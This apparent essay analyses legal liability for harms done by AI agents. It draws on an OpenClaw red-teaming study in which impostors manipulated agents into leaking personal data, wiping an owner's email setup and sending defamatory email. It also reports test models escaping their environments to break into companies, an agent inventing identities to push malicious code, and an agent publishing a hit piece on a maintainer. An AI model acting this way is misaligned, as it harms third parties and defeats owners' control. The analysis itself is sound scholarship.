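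The two sides also use "sandbox" differently. The lab's virtual machines protected the researchers' personal computers, but not the agents' own mailboxes and files, where most of the damage happened.

OpenClaw's warning against sharing an agent became much more prominent after the study. On February 21, its *Security* page did not open with a notice that it assumed a single trusted operator, but by February 26 it did. The paper came out between those dates, but it may not have prompted the change, because Steinberger was also dealing with other reports about shared agents.

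The general danger was known before the study. By January 4, an OpenClaw page warned owners that people who message them could try to trick the agent. The page also described an incident on the project's first day involving `find ~`, a command that lists the files in a user's home folder.

### The authors' reply

Shapira and colleagues admit they departed from OpenClaw's advice, but say the tests were meant to "match the types of situations publicly deployed agents will inevitably face". They say they wanted to show how quickly an agent's capabilities can turn into weaknesses when people are free to interact with it, not to criticize an unfinished product, and they thank OpenClaw's contributors.

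Both sides can be right, because groups may use software that is unsuitable for them. Steinberger's own post supports the authors here. He writes that most of the project's security work addresses threats from multiple users. He says most people never face these threats, but those who do are now running OpenClaw in production. By July, OpenClaw listed group chats and use by several people as supported if the members trusted each other. The study would still not meet that condition, because its participants had agreed to attack the agents. Some of the non-owners in case 2 did not belong to the lab, and the owner had never mentioned them to the agents.

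Email is a more serious problem for the maintainers' objection, because an assistant with only one user still reads messages from strangers if it manages that user's inbox. OpenClaw's February advice warns that prompt injection can arrive in an email, a web page or an attachment "even if only you can message the bot". In case 5, Shapira sent Doug and Mira large attachments, which brought down the email server they used. Closing the Discord server to visitors would not have stopped her. The study did not measure how often such attacks succeed against agents with ordinary settings.

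### The objection to calling agents "rogue"

Some commentators indirectly support holding the owner responsible, by criticizing how people talk about agents. In *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions*, Boran (2026) objects to social media posts that presented the study as showing agents drifting towards sabotage because it benefits them. Boran compares Ash's behavior in case 1 to "smashing the filing cabinet because it can't find the shredder". Boran thinks readers should worry instead that people give such systems access to email, files and servers without reliable ways to check who is asking, what that person may do, and whether an action can be undone.

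Someone decided to grant that access, and someone left out those checks. Readers who are told that an agent "went rogue" already have something to blame, so they have less reason to ask who these people were. Nguyen and colleagues raised the same concern about investigations of companies.

Glyn Moody makes a similar criticism in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), calling "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. Moody was writing about later incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it. A reader who thinks of the agents as rogue may overlook what the company did.

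Avoiding the word "rogue" does not show that the owner is the right person to hold responsible. Boran writes that "we" are deploying these systems, and "we" could include the companies that build them. Boran's headline, that agents follow instructions badly, also fits some cases poorly. In case 8, Ash followed its instructions closely, but they came from the wrong person. In another incident that Moody describes, an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. "Following instructions badly" understates what that agent did, although the institute was still running it.

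### What an owner can be expected to know

It may be unfair to hold owners responsible for risks that experts discovered only by experimenting. The owners in the study worked in an AI laboratory, yet even harmless instructions had results they did not expect. When they told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had specified when to stop, and they needed several days to get the instruction right. Shapira and colleagues write that people gradually learned to protect themselves against earlier internet threats, but that most do not yet understand what it means to delegate authority to an agent that keeps running.

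*OpenClaw Is Not A Bus* reports a similar case involving Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta Superintelligence. Her agent began rapidly deleting her real inbox after she misconfigured a setting meant to make it ask before acting, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. She called this a "rookie mistake". No stranger was involved, so the rule of one trusted person per agent would not have helped. It is hard to demand more skill than Yue's from someone who installed OpenClaw to sort newsletters.

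One reply is that such a person should not have installed OpenClaw. The security company Trend Micro points out that users can grant it any permission without enforced security checks, and says this makes it "unsuitable for casual use". *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) also reported security experts' concerns in Fortune on February 12, while the test was still running.

A fair standard could separate the general danger from the particular way an agent fails. Someone who lets strangers talk to an agent with access to private email can foresee that one of them may trick it into disclosing something. The owner doesn't need to predict which trick will work. Negligence in law similarly depends on whether a person took reasonable care.

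Even an owner who meets this standard cannot prevent every harm. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports more than 400 known vulnerabilities in the software by late April, over 100 of them rated high in severity. Steinberger says the project has fixed authentication bugs and ways of escaping the sandbox. If one of these flaws had let an attacker in, an owner who had followed all the advice could still have suffered or caused a loss, and the argument that the owner chose the settings would no longer apply.

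### Whether a warning moves responsibility to the user

Developers often know about dangers that users don't. But if a developer has clearly explained a danger that the user can easily avoid, the developer has a good argument that the user accepted the risk. This argument works fairly well against the lab, whose members had the skills to follow OpenClaw's advice and chose an unusual setup for research.

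This argument is weaker against ordinary users, who may never have found the warning or been able to act on it. The security page grew from 4.3 kilobytes on January 4 to 43 kilobytes on February 21, so an owner who read it carefully in January would have missed most of the later advice. Much of the longer version is configuration settings that mean little to non-programmers.

Responsibility also depends on the default settings. IMDA tells users to be prepared to add guardrails themselves, but it also describes OpenClaw's settings as permissive by default. It thinks users should accept the risks knowingly, not because they overlooked a default. An owner who opens private messages to everyone has turned off the pairing codes and can reasonably be asked why. But an owner without a sandbox may never have heard of one. The maintainers chose to leave the sandbox off by default, so they keep part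 of the responsibility, even if they warned about it somewhere on a long page.

A warning also does not bind people who never received it. The people whose emails Ash disclosed had not agreed to OpenClaw's assumptions about trust. A warning may affect how the owner and the developers share responsibility, but the victims still have a complaint.

### An impostor's orders

Case 8 is a difficult test for this view because Wendler gave no order. A non-owner used his display name, opened a new private channel, and had Ash delete its memory and hand over administrative access. If Wendler was responsible, it was for how he had set Ash up. He had let other people talk to an agent that could rewrite its own instructions, and Ash had no firm rule for checking that a message came from him.

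Following OpenClaw's advice to limit who can trigger an agent could have kept out a stranger using any name. By May, OpenClaw also listed recognizing Discord users by name as a dangerous setting that owners should leave off. But the impostor was a study participant with permission to talk to Ash, so Wendler would have had to exclude people he had invited.

Wendler also had no simple way to give visitors less power than he had. As IMDA notes, OpenClaw has no built-in, fine-grained permissions for individual users, so a visitor who could talk to Ash could try to use everything Ash had access to. Wendler could have kept visitors away or given Ash fewer tools, and it is fair to ask him to answer for doing neither.

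Treating the impostor's orders as the owner's would be much harder to justify. The impostor planned the deception and knew whose files Ash would delete. The software also contributed to the failure by keeping conversations separate, so Ash's earlier detection of the false name did not carry over. Separating conversations helps protect privacy, so an owner could reasonably want it without realizing that it would also let a rejected impostor try again.

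As in case 1, the loss in case 8 fell mostly on Wendler. In case 11, Shapira impersonated him to spread a false accusation, and other people received the message. They could reasonably have expected Wendler to stop Ash and send a correction once he found out, even though he had not written or approved it. He controlled the machine, and a real impostor would have had good reason to stay hidden.

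## The view that existing liability law can assign the loss

A court can decide who pays for a loss even when people disagree about who deserves the blame. On this view, someone harmed by an AI agent can already sue under ordinary law, without waiting for a special statute. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of what is needed while governments debate new rules.

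Lawyers largely agree that the agent cannot be the defendant. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable for harm, according to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries that opens with OpenClaw, calls the principle "not in serious dispute" and adds that the law attributes an agent's actions to its owner.

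The owner's liability is less settled. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that no one can yet say who is liable when an agent breaks into a company on its own. A victim cannot sue the software, so they have to choose among the person who made the request, the owner, the framework developer and the provider, and then prove a case against one of them.

### An early example: Moffatt v. Air Canada

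In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the statement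 was wrong, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it.

Moffatt's claim was easy because a single company ran the chatbot and offered it to customers, and nobody had tricked it. In cases 3 and 11 of the OpenClaw study, by contrast, a stranger manipulated the agent, and the victims had not relied on anything it wrote. The decisions of the tribunal that heard Moffatt's claim also do not bind other courts.

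### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so, that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the failure and was a foreseeable result of it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to make AI companies pay regardless of fault if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is hard to show because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care for AI involves. Calo thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better precautions, as they have in computer security.

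Foreseeability may become easier to prove. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* said that a defendant would find it harder to call such breaches unforeseeable if they became more frequent. The OpenClaw study could have a similar effect, because it has been public since February 2026 and describes what may happen when someone connects an agent with a full mailbox to a public chat server. OpenClaw's own security advice also helps claimants, because courts often accept a maker's instructions as evidence of what a careful user would do.

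California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that others share the fault. An owner sued over case 3 therefore could not argue that Jarvis forwarded the email by its own choice, but could argue that nobody would expect an agent that refuses to give out a Social Security number to forward an email containing it. The statute does not impose liability on anyone who would otherwise have won on the facts.

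The kind of loss is often a bigger obstacle. Courts in the United States and England readily award damages for injuries and broken property, but are much more reluctant when carelessness has caused only distress or financial loss.

### The law of agency

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. A principal is bound by a contract that they authorized an agent to sign. Employers are also liable for many wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. Applying this rule to AI agents would help victims, who would not need to show that the owner made a mistake. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* makes this comparison when discussing a break-in by OpenAI's models, saying that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had done the same.

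A principal can also be bound by an act they never authorized. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an outsider must prove that the principal's own words or conduct suggested that the agent had authority, that the outsider believed this, and that the belief was reasonable. The doctrine fits a hypothetical example from Li, in which an agent with permission to write on behalf of an insurance claims adjuster misreads a shared inbox and sends a settlement offer to the wrong claimant. The insurer gave the agent that role, so the recipient has some reason to treat the offer as genuine.

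Agency law is difficult to apply to AI agents because its "agents" have always been human, as Newman (2026) points out in *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees*. The American Law Institute's Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, which cannot itself be an agent. To address this, Li cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents have no intentions, legal responsibility falls on the people or companies in the position of principal.

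Li also relies on Mobley v. Workday, in which a California federal court ruled in July 2024 that a discrimination claim over software for screening job applicants could proceed. The court considered whether Workday, which supplied the software, could be an agent of the employers that used it. Li instead describes the court as treating the AI system as the employer's agent. The case supports suing a supplier to which someone has delegated a task, but it does not establish that software can be an agent in law.

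Even if courts extended these rules to software, they would have to decide which acts fall within an agent's role. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that an AI agent may pursue its assigned goal by methods that go beyond its authorized scope. Employers are usually liable for an employee who does assigned work in a forbidden way, but not for one who is pursuing private business. An AI agent has no private business, so a court could not use the same distinction.

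### Product liability

Product liability applies to companies that supply a defective product. Under the usual American test for a defective design, the claimant must show that the product carried a foreseeable risk, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it, and that the defect caused injury or property damage. In *Agentic AI Part II*, Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether safer designs were feasible and whether the developer properly considered the risks of autonomous operation.

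OpenClaw already offered a sandbox in February 2026 but left it off by default, so the maintainers could hardly argue that a safer design was unfeasible. A claimant could also argue that the warnings were inadequate, but the maintainers had plainly warned against letting several people share an agent. Whether software counts as a product is still disputed in American courts. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that claimants against chatbot companies use the design argument partly to avoid Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

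The European Union has settled much of this by legislation. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, including software, whether installed or used over the internet. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider how the product can change by learning after its release.

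A private person can claim under the directive only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. An owner whose agent wiped family photographs could therefore claim the cost of restoring them, but probably nothing if a free backup existed. In case 1, for example, Chris Wendler's emails survived on the email company's website. According to the directive's preamble, an infringement of privacy, such as a leak, should not by itself trigger liability under the directive.

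The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. This exclusion probably protects volunteers who contribute to OpenClaw. But a business that builds the free software into a product it sells is also liable for defects in that software.

### Unjust enrichment

The fourth route is unjust enrichment, which is based on the defendant's gain. In general, a claimant must show that the defendant received a benefit at the claimant's expense and that keeping it without paying would be unjust. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan, who are among the OpenClaw study's co-authors, have written about applying this doctrine to technology companies.

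Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, identify the benefit as the human-made writing and art that companies use to train their models without paying. They argue that copyright law offers only two outcomes, both bad. Either the training is illegal and has to stop, or it is legal and the creators get nothing. Unjust enrichment would let creators collect roughly the market value of their contribution but not forbid the training. They favor the doctrine because it is flexible and fills gaps left by other law, and they think American courts could use it against foreign firms. They do not present it as a complete solution, and they discuss the difficulty of tracing whose work went into a model.

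*Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm*, by Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, had already applied the law of unjust enrichment to social media platforms whose algorithms promote divisive and false content. Shapira and colleagues cite this article and write that courts may order developers to give up profits they made unjustly at other people's expense, and that the prospect of losing those profits should encourage safer designs.

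*Unreal and Unjust* (Gordon-Tapiero, 2025), which deals with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), comes closer to the problem of misused agents. The victim often cannot find the person who made the deepfake, but in an unjust enrichment claim the defendant is the company that developed the technology. Gordon-Tapiero adds that the profits may be easier to measure, because they are monetary and belong to a small number of companies.

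The argument is harder to make for an agent that leaks or defames. In the training example, the creator's work goes directly into the company's product. The person whose emails Jarvis disclosed gave Moonshot AI, the provider, nothing it could sell, and any fee for processing the conversation would have been tiny. A claimant could argue that the company profited by saving money on safeguards, but would still have to show that this saving came at the claimant's expense. Many American courts are also unfamiliar with unjust enrichment. *Unjust Enrichment*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, says that it has been hard to find a consistent place for the doctrine in American legal thought.

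### Case 3: the disclosed personal data

Daniel Varga, the owner in case 3, was fictional, so legal analysis requires imagining a real person in his place. Shapira and colleagues gave him an address in Texas and a shoe refund to claim, and the email requesting the refund contained the numbers that the agent, Jarvis, later disclosed. Jarvis had declined to send some of this information, so the researchers sent it manually. Later Aditya Ratan Jannali, whom Jarvis did not know, made up a story about a project, mentioned Varga by name, claimed an urgent deadline and obtained the emails.

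Varga's strongest claim would be against the requester, for deliberately intruding on his private affairs. American courts generally require an intentional intrusion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and tricking an agent into handing over someone's medical and financial details could meet that test. Varga would recover nothing if he could not find the requester or the requester had no money. Jannali himself would have a good defense, because he was taking part in an authorized experiment.

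Varga could not sue himself as the agent's owner, and he might recover less from others because he had sent a shop far more information than a refund required and then let strangers talk to the agent that managed his mailbox. Another person mentioned in the emails might sue him. Jarvis's longer list included an exchange containing a personal secret about Natalie Shapira, and someone in her position could argue that Varga carelessly exposed it. But a court may doubt that a private person who receives an email owes the sender a duty to secure it. The argument would be much stronger against a clinic or a bank that let an agent read its customers' messages.

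If a company had set up Jarvis for Varga, negligence would be the best claim against it. The company would have removed restrictions that OpenClaw recommended and exposed a mailbox to strangers, which obviously risks a leak. But Varga would have difficulty proving a loss. If nobody used the bank number, he would have little to show beyond anxiety and the cost of watching his accounts. Hu (2023), in *Mainstreaming Unjust Enrichment and Restitution in Data Security Law*, writes that it is notoriously difficult for data breach victims to win class actions against companies, and proposes using unjust enrichment more to enforce companies' duty to protect personal data.

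To bring a claim against the framework developers, Varga would have to argue that OpenClaw's design was defective, for instance because it could not give a visitor fewer powers than the owner. This claim is weak because whoever set up Jarvis had widened its permissions against the developers' advice, the software was free, and the harm involved neither injury nor property damage.

The facts better support a design claim against Moonshot AI. Jarvis refused the direct request, which shows that its model could treat the Social Security number as sensitive. Varga could argue that a reasonable provider would have trained the model to remove such numbers from forwarded text. He would need evidence that this training was feasible and would probably have worked, and he would face the same objection about the kind of harm.

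A European victim could also seek compensation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers distress as well as financial loss when an organization mishandles personal data. But the regulation does not apply to a private person's purely personal activities, so many people running OpenClaw at home would be exempt from it.

### Case 11: the defamatory mass email

In case 11, Shapira posed as Wendler and had Ash send an email. Nobody could have sued over it, because defamation requires a false statement about an identifiable person. If Shapira had named a real private individual, that person would also have had to prove that the statement reached someone else, that it harmed the plaintiff's reputation, and that the defendant was at least careless about whether it was true.

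The claim against the impostor would be very strong. The impostor invented the accusation, knew it was false and asked the agent to spread it as widely as possible. Using an agent to write and send the emails would not excuse the impostor, since someone who has another person distribute a lie is still responsible for it. The remaining problem would be finding the impostor, which was easy in the study but may not be elsewhere.

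Suing the owner would be legally harder, because the result depends on how the law classifies Ash. If a court treated Ash as a tool, Wendler would resemble someone whose email account a criminal had hijacked. He would be liable only if he had been careless, for example by letting Ash accept orders without checking the sender's account number. If a court treated Ash like a human agent, apparent authority might make Wendler liable even if he had been careful. The recipients had some reason to connect Ash with him, since the owners had introduced their agents to the lab by having them send greetings. It would not matter whether Ash had good reason to mistake Shapira for Wendler, because the doctrine depends on what outsiders believed about Ash.

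The first approach seems fairer to an owner who took sensible precautions, and it fits existing law better. The second favors the victim, who cannot see how the owner configured the agent. A court could reach a similar result under ordinary negligence law by requiring great care from anyone whose agent can email strangers.

Wendler's conduct after he discovered the emails would matter too. American law can hold people liable for leaving up defamatory material that they know about and control. If Ash had managed to post the accusation on Moltbook, and Wendler had knowingly left it there, the victim would have had a separate claim against him that did not depend on the impersonation.

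Product liability offers little against the framework developers, because damage to a reputation is not damage to property. A claimant might instead sue Moonshot AI for defamation, since its model composed the message. The closest American decision favors the company. In May 2025, a Georgia court dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The only person who had seen the statement did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Ash's recipients had more reason to believe its message, which was urgent, came from an agent they knew, and carried no such warning. But Moonshot AI could reply that an impostor supplied the false information.

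Under the reasoning in Gordon-Tapiero's deepfake article, the victim could sue the provider without finding the impostor. That reasoning is weaker here because Moonshot AI sells a general-purpose model and would have earned almost nothing from Ash's emails, whereas a company that sells a tool for making deepfakes may earn much of its income from harmful uses. The doctrine would fit better if a company earned substantial revenue from agents that regularly sent such messages and chose not to prevent the messages.

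### The break-ins of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents run by AI companies broke into other organizations' systems. The best-known case began as an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards switched off. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a notice to clients of the law firm Ballard Spahr, the models found a flaw on July 9 in the only software linking their test environment to the outside world. Two days later they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and carried out about 17,000 actions there. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic attributed the intrusions to a configuration mistake that had left test environments connected to the internet.

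Meta also reported that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, and blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, warns against treating the summer's incidents as one problem, because their causes seem quite different. It adds that none of the three it examined happened in ordinary commercial use.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to these events. Cohen and colleagues cite a part of the Act that covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could count as reckless. The Act also lets victims sue, and an executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the Attorney General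 to prioritize cases involving AI.

This argument leaves the question of intent unresolved. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the person must still have entered the computer intentionally, and OpenAI says it was trying to keep its models contained. The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not settle the question, because both defendants deliberately sent software to other people's machines. In United States v. Morris, a student was convicted after a self-copying program he released spread further than he intended. In Bowen v. Porsche, a carmaker sent its customers' cars an update that caused unintended damage. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

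Calo doubts that prosecutors would succeed. He thinks the company or individual would have to be at least reckless, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026). In August, a federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, an AI company whose agents had covertly entered private Amazon customer accounts. The Independent Tribune notes that those agents were acting for human users, which makes the decision more relevant to someone running OpenClaw than to an escaped test model.

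Negligence seems a more promising claim for the organizations that the models broke into, because they would not have to prove intent. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that his company would not sue, so the best-known incident may not lead to a ruling on negligence. He called on policymakers to consider the legal framework for this kind of risk. Public authorities may still act. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

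These incidents are simpler in one respect than those in the OpenClaw study. OpenAI had trained the models, switched off the safeguards and run the test, so a victim would not have to choose among an owner, a provider and a framework developer. A smaller incident in Australia is closer to everyday use of OpenClaw. According to Axios, a user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room. Losing a place in a class would hardly justify a lawsuit, and many of the harms that personal agents cause may also be too small to litigate.

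### Several causes and incomplete records

Critics of existing law point out that many people contribute to a single failure. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) calls this the "many hands" problem. In its example, a user tells an agent to organize project materials and send an update. If confidential information reaches the wrong group, the cause may be the vague instruction, the agent's planning, the add-on that fetched the documents or the settings that allowed the message.

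Courts regularly deal with harm that has several causes, even though it is hard to blame on one person. In many legal systems, a victim can recover the full amount from one of several wrongdoers, who can then claim a share from the others. One expert told the Independent Tribune that it would be like a homeowner suing a shop over a faulty product and the shop then suing the manufacturer. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim merely because a third party, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. The rules vary more among American states. In some, each defendant pays only its own share, so if one has disappeared, the victim bears that part of the loss. A victim must also prove that at least one defendant did something wrong, which can be impossible if everyone took reasonable care.

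The second complaint is that nobody can fully explain why a language model took a particular action. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, answers that courts need not always "pierce the black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the event. Similar reasoning applies to Case 3. The conversation shows that Jarvis gave a stranger a Social Security number, and people can recognize this as a failure without examining the model's internal calculations.

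Lior's answer works less well when the victim has to show that a particular precaution would have made a difference. A language model does not always respond to the same request in the same way. In case 16, Doug refused to move a file and Mira moved it, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. If better training would have prevented a disclosure only some of the time, the victim will find it harder to prove that the lack of that training caused the disclosure. Experts could run the request many times on the model with and without that training, and a civil court usually requires only a probability above one half. But these tests require access to the old version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

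European claimants have more help with such evidence. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can try to rebut these presumptions. The rules do not help much if the only logs would have been on a private owner's computer and the owner kept none.

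### Free software and owners who cannot pay

OpenClaw is free, and Li notes that Steinberger handed the project to an open-source foundation when he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Free software licenses usually disclaim all liability. A disclaimer cannot bind the victim of an email that someone else's agent sent, but the victim may still have no seller to sue.

Another business in the chain is often a seller. Moonshot AI and Anthropic charge for access to their models, and companies such as MyClaw.ai charge for hosting OpenClaw. Under the EU directive, a business that sells a product built on free software cannot shift liability to the volunteers who wrote that software. A negligence claim does not require a sale, though a court may hesitate to impose a broad duty on people who give their work away. The gap in liability is widest when a private person runs OpenClaw with a model downloaded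 for free, because the victim may then have a realistic claim only against the owner.

That owner may have little money. Lior suggests that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, while companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Victims would then have a defendant able to pay damages, but a provider could have to pay for harm caused by an owner's reckless settings that it knew nothing about.

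Insurance would be another source of money, but coverage was becoming less certain in 2026. Businesses commonly buy general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, and often defamation and invasion of privacy. They may also have insurance for professional mistakes or cyber incidents. In July, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers had never designed conventional policies for AI agents. In September, Rosanes (2026) described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* a think tank's warning that policies that do not mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

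Some insurers responded by excluding AI explicitly. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing such exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most brokers' clients had not checked whether they were affected. Many US insurers use standard wording from a company called ISO, which has offered exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. One version applies only to the part of a policy that covers defamation and privacy, the two kinds of harm in cases 3 and 11.

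John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new clauses. In Case 11, for example, a human impostor invented the accusation and an AI agent sent it, so an insurer and its customer could disagree about whether the harm arose out of AI or ordinary human fraud.

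Other insurers saw a market for covering AI agents. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that Cowbell launched a separate policy in November 2026 for small and medium-sized businesses. It covers liability for AI agents, including situations outside standard policies. A business policy does not help the victim of an agent that someone runs at home. Governments dealt with a similar problem for cars by requiring drivers to buy insurance, and they could do the same for owners whose agents can send messages or spend money.

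Insurers would first have to estimate how often agents cause harm and how much that harm costs. Li thinks this is the main unsettled problem, because agents do not behave the same way each time and often leave too few records to show what they did and why. Insurers could require detailed logs and approval for risky actions as a condition of coverage, which would give owners a financial reason to adopt both before any harm occurred.

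## The view that authority must be verifiable, traceable and revocable

Before anyone can sue over an AI agent's actions or insure against them, someone has to find out whose agent it was and who told it to act. Some researchers and policy specialists want to solve that problem first. They argue that people cannot assign blame fairly until agents run on systems that record who authorized what, and that the person in charge must be able to withdraw an agent's authority at any time.

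The participants in the OpenClaw study knew one another, and the lab kept logs. Assigning blame is much harder without either, as an incident elsewhere that month shows.

### The Matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the account "crabby-rathbun" proposed a small change to make the code faster (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had written up this task to give beginners practice. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice.

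Nobody claimed the agent at first. Shambaugh asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. The owner had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

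The owner told Shambaugh that they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared. They had supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After people objected to the post, the owner told the agent to act more professionally. The owner left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

Shambaugh could check only part of this story. Activity on GitHub, the website where the agent had proposed its code, showed that the agent had been active for 59 hours without a long break and had published the post attacking him eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. He put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the post without the owner's instruction or approval, 20 percent that the owner directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These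 are his own estimates, and he may not be impartial because he was the target of the post.

He thinks the answer makes little difference to the public, because personal attacks have become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. But it makes a large difference to how much the owner is to blame, because ordering an attack on a stranger is worse than failing to supervise an agent. The owner did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had entered the agent's personality file, which the agent could edit itself. Complete logs might have settled both questions, but only the owner could have kept them.

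Shambaugh calls the agent untraceable, which may be slightly too strong, because GitHub and the model providers probably held account or payment records that a court could have ordered them to hand over. But few volunteers would go to court over a blog post, and an owner who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no records with a model provider.

Shambaugh contrasts the agent with the news site Ars Technica, whose article about the incident included quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, its reporter apologized, and readers knew whom to criticize. He wants rules that would make this possible for agents too. They would require AI agents to be identified, make their owners liable, make ownership traceable, and oblige platforms to enforce all three.

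### Proposals for connecting agents to people

Researchers had proposed ways of doing this before the incident, and Shapira and colleagues relate their cases to three of these proposals. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, starts from principal-agent theory, which economists and lawyers use to study what can go wrong when one person acts for another. He identifies three problems with AI agents. An agent has more information about its actions than the person who assigned the task, it has discretion over how to do the task, and it lacks the mechanisms that keep a human agent loyal.

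Kolt thinks that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement work poorly on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. He proposes technical measures, including agent identifiers, real-time surveillance and logs. Shapira and colleagues see an example of the problem of discretion he describes in case 1, where Ash had enough freedom over its owner's email software to wipe it.

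Yonadav Shavit and colleagues list seven practices for running agents safely. They include limiting what an agent can do, requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, logging the agent's reasoning and actions, and having other AI systems monitor it. Each agent should also have a unique identifier that can be traced to a human principal, and people should be able to shut it down safely mid-task.

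Alan Chan and colleagues propose infrastructure that many agents would share, much as websites share HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages. It would have three functions: attribution, which ties each action to an agent or a person; interaction, which covers oversight and communication between agents; and response, which covers reporting incidents and reversing damage. In case 1, a way to reverse the reset could have saved Chris Wendler from reinstalling his email software by hand.

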